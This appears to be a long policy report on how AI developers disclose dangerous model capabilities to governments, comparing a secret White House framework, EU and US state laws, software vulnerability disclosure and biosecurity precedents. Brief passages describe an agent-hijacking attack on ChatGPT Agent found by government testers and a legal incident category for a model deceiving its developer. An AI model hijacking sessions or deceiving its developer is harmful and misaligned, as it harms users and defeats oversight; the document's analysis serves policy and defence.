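The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. On 3 August a White House official said it had been ready by the deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, though it may not have been complete. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays reports that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. It adds that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together.

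Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give details of the framework only to participating companies. Under that plan, other developers cannot read rules they may one day have to follow, and neither can allied governments that hope to get a model early. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

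Some of the contents have leaked. According to 高, the framework applies only to closed models, and presidential advisers told the companies that the government would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now. The exemption may be narrower, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes it as covering lower-cost open models. Either version raises a safety concern, because a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, once they are capable enough to be dangerous.

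The trusted partner list is just as obscure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but the government hasn't published who the members are or why it chose them.

The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said a coalition from left and right was asking for its release. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. At the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law to require risk assessments and outside testing. No federal law yet required them.

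### What CAISI and AISI receive

Two government institutes were testing models before any of this. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, in return for feedback to the companies on how to make the models safer. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026).

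AISI works in much the same way. It has no legal power to demand a model, so what it sees depends on what each developer offers. OpenAI described an example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). To test its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of them, versions of its models without some of the protections, and internal guidance on what the models should refuse. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to change its systems.

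CAISI's part in the same work shows why government testers need more than test results. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and learned how the system was built. It later found two security flaws in the released version that it could not have found from test results alone. An attacker who combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

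Developers mostly get advice back from governments. In June CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the Amazon report and, by Anthropic's account, found both sets extraordinarily strong. Yet CAISI is part of the department that had restricted the model. A company can use a favourable test by the government's own experts as evidence, but not as permission.

After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to share more with government. It will give government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, with staff to help them. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers with them before publication, supply computing power for government tests and take part in the clearinghouse. Anthropic can interpret or change these promises, and the most important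 one, early access, depends on its own judgement of what counts as a material advance.

The public sees a little of this work. CAISI shares some information about models' capabilities, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* explains, and developers often summarise outside tests in their system cards. The article also cites a June Wall Street Journal report that the White House had curbed CAISI. That report and the NSA's new role under the order suggest that decisions about the most capable models were moving from a civilian office to an intelligence agency that publishes very few of its findings.

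### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ computing operations. The notice can come months before release, but it doesn't cover what the model can do.

The details come in the Safety and Security Model Report, which is required by the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must give the report to the EU AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, by the time they put the model on the European market. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

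The report has to explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and how it assessed them. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That is more than the public got from the system cards that Reed and colleagues checked. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law, and officials must protect trade secrets under the Act. The developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

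The weak point is timing, because a regulator that receives a long technical report on launch day has no time to study it before release, though it can still question the company or act afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

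California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

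Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. Test results do not normally count, so a company that discovered in the laboratory that its model could break into hospitals would have no incident to report.

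One duty in SB 53 can apply to unreleased models. About every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or the incident reports, through public records requests. Because the summaries cover only risks from internal use, the state might learn no sooner than the public what a criminal could do with a released model.

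New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law, applying to large developers with over $500 million in revenue and requiring them to publish a safety framework. Developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The state had opened registration for developers by November 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

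Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and is similar, but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require them, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could check claims that readers of a system card have to take on trust. But annual audits are too slow to warn anyone about a model due out next month.

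| Channel | What the developer hands over | When | To whom | Is it confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Access to a covered frontier model | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | US federal government | Yes, and so are the benchmark and the framework |
| Gold Eagle (voluntary) | Software flaws, for checking and repair | As they are found | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | The order sets no rule |
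| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Access to models and, in some cases, safeguards | Before and after release | CAISI | Mostly; some results are published |
| AISI testing (voluntary) | Access to models and safeguards, sometimes with protections removed | Often before release | AISI | Mostly; some results are published |
| EU Code of Practice (binding on those who sign) | Full report on risks, tests and safeguards | By launch in the EU, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | EU AI Office | Yes, apart from a summary where needed |
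| California SB 53, release report | Summary of risk assessments | At or before release | The public | No, but redactions are allowed |
| California SB 53, internal use | Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use | About every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to an appropriate authority | Yes |
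| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework; critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Framework to the public, incidents to the state | Framework is public |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual audit | Audits from 2028 | Independent auditor, for the audit | Framework is public |

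## What does the disclosure of software flaws teach?

Most rules on reporting what an AI model can do are less than two years old. Security researchers have argued for more than thirty years over the similar problem of whom to tell first about a flaw in software that millions of people use. Their usual answer, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, has often worked, and its failures are well documented.

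### From discovery to publication

The finder of a flaw works out which company or project makes the product and sends that vendor a private report. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes what should happen next. The vendor checks the report, replies quickly and says when it expects to have a patch, and the two sides agree to publish on the same day. Before then, the finder may test the patch, and each side comments on the other's draft announcement. Companies that build the vendor's code into their own products may also get the patch privately. On the agreed date, the vendor releases the patch and both sides publish an account of the flaw.

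CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates disclosure when the vendor doesn't answer, when the finder and the vendor disagree about how serious the flaw is, or when several vendors have the same flaw. CERT/CC plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, unless it negotiates another date with the finder. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that use the vendor's code, sends a reminder, and normally publishes anyway.

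A software flaw remains dangerous after publication because somebody still has to install the patch. CERT/CC points out that a doctor's desktop computer may get an update long before the hospital's MRI scanner does. For a flaw in a phone app, telling the developer may be enough, because automatic updates can deliver the fix. For critical infrastructure, CERT/CC suggests that coordination may need to include the operators, which means many more people have to keep the flaw secret.

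### Deadlines and short embargoes

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for fixing flaws. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team that searches widely used products for zero-days, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now gives every vendor the same deadline.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes that day, unless the vendor commits to releasing one within 14 more days, in which case the details come out on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, with a possible extension of three.

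Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws from February 2015 to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and the remaining 60 became public without a patch. Project Zero argues that disclosing those 60 gave attackers little help, because a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. That argument is weaker now that AI models can do much of the work of building the rest.

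In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began to announce early that a flaw exists. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but it withholds all technical details (Willis, 2025). The aim is to alert companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may finish a fix that phone makers have not yet built into their own updates, which leaves the phones open to attack. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed more than 40 open reports, most of them about Apple software, with descriptions as vague as "Image Codecs". It also listed six flaws that had passed their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

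Google's Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It also doesn't normally give Google's own product teams early notice of flaws in other companies' software.

Some early sharing of flaws in open-source software is hard to avoid because many organisations distribute the same code. Those that distribute Linux share flaws privately on the linux-distros mailing list. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, an embargo can last at most 14 days, and should preferably last less than seven. Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect the systems on which those users' security depends. They may not warn their clients or other parts of their own company.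 A member that leaks must tell the list at once, investigate, and report how far the information spread.

Organisations apply publicly to join. Among other things, they must have a record of at least a year of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because a few days' notice would do little for the users of a distributor that takes months to act. AI companies could apply a similar test to early recipients, since even a trustworthy organisation gains little from early notice if it can't act on it. Embargoes can overrun even under strict rules. In early 2026, one on flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, lasted 14.15 days by Openwall's count, as those involved waited for patches to reach the main Linux code.

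### Why the threat of publication works

The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu set out the case for deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A vendor saves money by taking its time over a patch, while its customers lose money to attackers as they wait. Call the vendor's cost of delivering a patch after t weeks C(t), which falls as t grows, and the customers' losses L(t), which rise. The vendor feels only a share of those losses, λ, through lost sales and a damaged reputation. In simplified form:

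- The vendor minimises C(t) + λL(t), where λ is less than 1.
- Society minimises C(t) + L(t).

A software vendor waits too long to patch a flaw because it doesn't take all of the harm into account. Publishing the flaw before the patch is ready makes losses grow faster, including the vendor's share. A vendor that expects publication on a fixed date therefore has a reason to finish the patch by then.

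A hypothetical example shows why the disclosure date matters. Suppose that producing a patch in t weeks costs the vendor 144/t. Until the patch arrives, attacks cost customers 4 a week while the flaw is secret and 16 a week once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of those losses. With no disclosure deadline, the vendor minimises 144/t + t and takes 12 weeks, although six would be best for society.

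| The finder publishes | The patch arrives | Vendor's cost of patching | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the patch | Week 12 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| In week 6 | Week 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| In week 3 | Week 6 | 24 | 60 | 84 |

A six-week deadline gives the best result. A three-week deadline doesn't produce the patch any sooner, because working faster would cost the vendor more than its share of the damage from attacks. Customers are then exposed for three weeks to everyone who has read the announcement, which is worse than having no deadline.

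Real vendors do seem to patch faster when flaws are published. Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But patches also carry a risk. In 2006, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that attacks spiked after a previously secret flaw was patched, then declined. These data come from the early 2000s, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size today.

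### Four embargoes and how they ended

In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to reach each other. An attacker could send a DNS server forged answers until one matched a pending request, and then redirect everyone who relied on that server. The flaw was in the protocol's design, so it affected many vendors' software. On 31 March sixteen experts met at Microsoft's campus to plan a joint fix, and on 8 July the main vendors released patches together.

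Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until a conference talk on 6 August. Some doubted that the flaw was new or serious, and Kaminsky briefed a few of them privately to win their support. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a researcher outside that group, published a nearly correct guess. Matasano Security, where one of the briefed researchers worked, then posted a full explanation by mistake. Working attack code was public within two days. About then Kaminsky reported that 52% of people who tested their servers on his website were still vulnerable, down from 86% in the first days after the patch. The vendors had kept the secret for over three months, but it lasted only 13 days once the patch was out and outsiders knew there was something to find.

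Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Neel Mehta of Google reported it to the OpenSSL project on 1 April, after Google had written a fix. According to a timeline that Ben Grubb compiled for the Sydney Morning Herald, the web infrastructure company CloudFlare had fixed its systems by 31 March and Akamai did so by 4 April. Amazon, Yahoo and the makers of Ubuntu learned of the flaw only when the public did, and no published criterion explained why other companies had known earlier.

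OpenSSL had planned to publish the fix on 9 April. But the Finnish company Codenomicon had independently found the same flaw, and Finland's cybersecurity authority contacted OpenSSL about it on 7 April. OpenSSL decided that two discoveries so close together made waiting too risky, and it released the fix that day. Soon afterwards, someone used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency.

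Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of processors that let one program read another's secrets, or the operating system's. Google Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about them on 1 June 2017. It extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days, the longest of only ten exceptions it lists. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but Linux developers had to make some of their repairs in public. Observers wondered why they were rushing a change that slowed computers down. On 2 January The Register reported that Intel's chips had a serious design flaw, and the companies published the next day.

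Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the US government's cyber response team, before the news came out because it had seen no sign of attacks using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The Chinese government could therefore have known before the US government did, although the report offered no evidence that it had. CERT/CC was not told either, and in its first public advice it said that a full fix required replacing the processor. Smaller cloud providers such as Joyent started work months after their largest competitors. Even after seven months, some patches were faulty, and in late January Intel told customers to stop installing one set of updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

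The closest precedent for a standing list of trusted partners is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008 it has given security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can prepare defences. Details shared through the program leaked in 2012. The researcher Luigi Auriemma had found a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature in May 2011, and Microsoft heard of it that August, according to a timeline from SANS Internet Storm Center (2012). Microsoft released the patch on 13 March 2012, and two days later code that used the flaw to crash computers was public. Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match what the company had given its MAPP partners. In May, Microsoft (2012) expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

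Thirteen years later, in July 2025, attackers broke into Microsoft SharePoint servers at dozens of government agencies and corporations, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). A researcher had demonstrated the underlying flaws at a hacking contest that May. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said that MAPP partners received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The attacks began on 7 July, a day before the first patches.

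Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft and others blamed Beijing for at least some of the attacks, and that several experts suspected a leak from MAPP. The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since an attacker could have found the flaws independently. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft restricted partners in countries where companies must report flaws to the government. Those partners now get general written descriptions without exploit code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

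In 2012 Microsoft had to identify the company responsible for the leak before it could act, and by then the code was public. Under the 2025 restriction, Microsoft doesn't need to catch anyone, because it treats every partner subject to a reporting law as a possible channel to that partner's government, however careful the partner is. This is hard on honest companies, but a non-disclosure agreement doesn't exempt them from their own country's law.

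### Governments that also break into systems

A government can use a report of a flaw to protect its own networks or to attack someone else's. The US government manages this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in November 2017. Agencies submit flaws they have discovered or acquired that are not publicly known. A board drawn from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian agencies then decides whether to disclose each one. It weighs how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw against the flaw's value for spying or police work. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and allies if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. If the board decides to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders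 the decision every year.

Outsiders can't tell how well this works. The first public count, released in early 2025, showed 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year but left out how many flaws the government had kept secret. Agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can also limit what the board may disclose.

Keeping a flaw secret can go badly wrong. The NSA used a Windows flaw for years through an exploit called EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

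China requires companies to tell the state about software flaws even if no one is exploiting them. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The same rule restricts publication before a patch exists and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including one with ties to the Ministry of State Security, a spy agency that runs hacking operations.

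The rule also penalises what other countries would consider good practice. In November 2021 Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, one of the most serious flaws of the decade, to the foundation that maintained the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not also told the government promptly.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes a narrower approach. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives a manufacturer 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. For an exploited flaw, the manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The reports go through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* to a national response team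 and, in all but exceptional cases, to ENISA at the same time. The team then alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

Dozens of experts objected while the law was still a proposal. In R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of agencies would hold a live database of unfixed flaws, which spies could use and criminals could steal. They added that even a short report might let a skilled reader reconstruct the flaw, and that researchers might stop reporting flaws if each report triggered government notices. EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter, said governments might add the flaws to their offensive arsenals. The signatories wanted the law to ban offensive use explicitly and to require reports only after a fix was public.

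The EU kept the 24-hour warning but allows some secrecy. A national team can delay passing on a report for security reasons, and the detailed rules from the European Commission (2026) cover reports that contain enough information to build an exploit. The Commission allows restrictions on ENISA's access only in particularly exceptional circumstances. The objections would be stronger if manufacturers had to report every unfixed flaw. They only have to report flaws that at least one attacker already has, though the list could still help any other attacker who saw it.

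Early access to an AI model raises a larger version of this conflict, because a government with the model can search for flaws itself. The NSA, whose director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, also runs the secretariat of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Flaws the agency found with a model would presumably go through that process. But the process was designed for individual flaws and offers little guidance on how long officials may keep a whole capability to themselves.

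### What changes when AI finds the flaw

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. By 2026 Linux's maintainers had concluded that this condition often doesn't hold for flaws found with AI. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because the security team has seen several researchers find such bugs around the same time, often on the same day. The finder should still withhold the code that triggers the bug.

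In the invented example above, this would raise the losses from a secret flaw to 16 a week, the same as for a public one. Secrecy then protects nobody, and the threat of publication no longer gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

Other maintainers have reached similar views. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied to a colleague who was tempted to give up embargoes on any flaw found with a language model, and pointed to maintainers of Linux and DNS software who seemed to agree. One contributor to the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* discussion disagreed, arguing that few people may have found a bug that anyone could find, and that publishing it draws everyone's attention to it.

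GNOME (2026), which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August, because its maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or never fixed it. The project rejected immediate publication as unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to drop everything.

Fixes can also reveal the flaw, as they did with Spectre and Meltdown. jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a Linux developer who posted a fix in public but explained the danger only to a closed list. Somebody else noticed the change, understood it and published the explanation, which ended the embargo. AI models that can read every change to a program's code make such discoveries much easier.

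The maintainers rely on their own experience, which is mostly with flaws that people found using tools anyone can use. A flaw that only a restricted model can find may stay secret for longer. The right length of embargo for AI-found flaws therefore depends on how far the finder's model is ahead of the models attackers can get, and neither the finder nor the vendor can measure that lead with much confidence.

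### How far the comparison holds for AI capabilities

Ordinary disclosure rules work well for the individual flaws that a model finds, because each has a vendor that can fix it. Anthropic's deadline for publishing the flaws Mythos Preview found is similar to the usual ones. The rules also suit jailbreaks, because the developer can repair its own safeguards.

Disclosure deadlines suit a dangerous AI capability much less well than they suit individual software flaws. A deadline works by putting pressure on a vendor that can remove the danger, but no company can issue a patch that stops models from being good at breaking into computers. The developer can restrict its own model, but thousands of software makers, hospitals, banks and utilities have to make the lasting repairs, and a private deadline puts no pressure on those that haven't heard about the problem. A fixed date could still stop a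 developer from keeping the news to itself indefinitely, but it couldn't be tied to when a patch is ready. This is a difficulty for proposals such as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that adapt the software disclosure system to AI.

A capability also affects everyone at once. The Spectre and Meltdown embargo covered a few chip makers and their largest customers, but left out the US government, CERT/CC and the smaller cloud companies. Almost every organisation with a computer has a reason to want early notice of a general hacking capability, so asking who needs to know doesn't shorten the list much. A narrower test is who could protect many other people in the time available, and the linux-distros rules already come close to it.

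Other developers can reproduce the capability, sometimes within months and without any leak. When OpenSSL learned that a second team had found Heartbleed, it published before its planned date. An AI developer could likewise end an embargo once a rival's model, or an open-weight one, shows a similar ability. It might learn of this late, since rivals also keep their test results private for a time.

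An early announcement also risks showing rivals and attackers that a capability is within reach. Project Zero can safely say that it has found a flaw in Apple's image software because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. But rivals and attackers may not know that a model can find zero-days in every major operating system until someone announces it.

The finder's interests also differ. Project Zero looks for flaws in other companies' products and tries to keep its findings from giving Google an advantage. An AI developer usually finds a dangerous capability in its own product, which it hopes to sell, and the early recipients of the finding may be its customers. That makes it harder to leave the timing of disclosure to the finder, as is usually done with software flaws.

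## What does biosecurity teach?

Biologists face a harder version of this problem than software researchers, because no patch makes people immune to a new virus and a dangerous result may stay dangerous for years. But scientists need each other's methods and data to check results, and health agencies need them to prepare defences. Biologists call work that could do serious harm as well as good "dual-use research of concern".

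Since 2011, scientists and journals have made three well-known attempts to publish potentially dangerous biology research while limiting who could read the details. An attempt to restrict two bird flu papers failed in 2012. In 2013, researchers withheld the gene sequence of a new toxin, which later proved less dangerous than they had feared. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft published a study of AI-designed proteins and let a nonprofit decide who may see the sensitive data.

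### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*.

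The US National Institutes of Health had funded both studies, so its advisers on dual-use research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out key details. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board feared bioterrorism and an accidental escape of the viruses. According to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair, several members who believed research should circulate freely still judged these findings too dangerous to publish in full.

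The board wanted selected scientists and health officials to get the missing details so they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses. By then, editors, reviewers, board members and officials had already read the papers, and Fouchier had described the main result at a conference in Malta that September.

The board could only advise. The editors of *Science* were willing to consider cutting the details, but they wanted the US government to plan how responsible researchers could get those details on request. That meant deciding who would hold the full papers, who could read them, and what would happen to a reader who passed them on.

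Two kinds of law made this difficult. US export controls generally exempt research that scientists publish or intend to publish. If the journals cut the details, that exemption might no longer cover the missing details, and sending them to a flu laboratory in Vietnam could have required a licence. Under freedom of information law, anyone could have requested the full papers if a federal agency held them, and the agency might have had to hand them over because they weren't classified. Classifying them would have shut out most of the people the board wanted to reach.

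Foreign governments also had reason to distrust a list drawn up in Washington, since countries had only recently settled a long dispute over sharing flu virus samples. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened its own panel, which supported publishing both papers in full, as MDedge's *U.S. Biosecurity Board Synchs with WHO on H5N1 Flu Papers* reports. The panel thought nobody could set up a system for restricted sharing quickly enough to meet the public health need.

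The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. According to NIH, the board had considered clarifications in the papers, the views of flu experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. It concluded that the results would help people tracking the virus. Fouchier had also clarified that, contrary to a widespread belief, the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it.

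The new evidence made publication look safer, but the board had also lost its preferred option, restricted sharing, because there was no channel for it. The board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody. Six members still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had designed the meeting to produce the result it did.

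### The Dutch export licence

*Nature* planned to publish Kawaoka's paper "subject to any outstanding regulatory or legal issues", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, and published it in May. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence first, because it considered sending his revised paper to a journal in the United States an export of sensitive technology under EU rules. He argued that the work was basic research, which the rules exempt, and threatened to send the paper without a licence. He eventually applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

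Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that it had never needed the licence. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside but did not decide whether the licence had been needed, since the government had already granted it. European scientists still did not know whether a government could stop them from submitting a paper.

The export rules may be the most practical lesson of the affair for anyone planning to share a dangerous AI finding with chosen people abroad. A plan that satisfies the developer, the journal and an expert board can still break the law when a file crosses a border. Governments can also use these rules quickly, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

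### A toxin with no known treatment

Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and in 2013 doctors had antitoxins for all seven known types. That October, a team mostly from the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type, found in a baby with botulism. They believed no existing antitoxin would work against it. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the team kept the gene sequence secret so that nobody could make the toxin before a treatment existed.

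The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to make such sequences public, but waived the rule. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) knew of no earlier case in which a life science journal had removed material for security reasons. Readers could learn that the toxin existed and how the team had found it, but not enough to make it.

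The team's leader, Stephen Arnon, asked to withhold the sequence, according to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). The journal's editors asked David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, for an opinion. GBH's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014) reports that Relman supported the decision because there would be no defence if somebody misused the toxin. An editorial published with the papers said the team had consulted officials from several federal agencies.

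Korch (2014) clarified in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that government officials had not recommended withholding the sequence and had placed no conditions on publication. The discoverers chose to withhold it, with the editors' consent, but the list of agencies could have led readers to think the government wanted it kept secret. AI developers could create the same impression if they mention that they consulted a government before restricting a model but don't say what the officials advised.

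CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin* reports that Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision but thought it left open several questions about how to handle future cases. One obvious gap was that other laboratories had no independent body to which they could apply for the sequence, though some were well qualified to use it. In a letter to the journal, Johnson (2014) described a high-security laboratory that had studied the bacterium and its toxins for 30 years and had its own plan for managing dual-use risks. Such a laboratory would presumably have passed any reasonable check.

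In 2015, scientists at the CDC, the US public health agency, and at the University of Wisconsin reported that the toxin was less of a threat than the first papers had suggested, as CIDRAP explains. An existing antitoxin could neutralise it.

Withholding the sequence was still a reasonable decision in 2013. If the toxin had been untreatable, publishing the sequence could have done great harm, and waiting seemed to have few drawbacks. But only people with access to the material could test the claim used to justify secrecy, and the same limit applies to the private results in the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers. An AI developer that keeps such results private can reduce the risk of error by giving its evidence to at least one outside laboratory or institute that has reason to look for mistakes.

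The California team also chose to withhold the sequence until a treatment was available. This made more sense than setting an arbitrary date, since the sequence would be much less dangerous once doctors could treat its victims. But secrecy makes a treatment harder to find or test, because few laboratories have the information.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

Scientists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA for it from a company. Many of these companies check the customer and use software to compare the requested sequence with those of known toxins and viruses. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, showed that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

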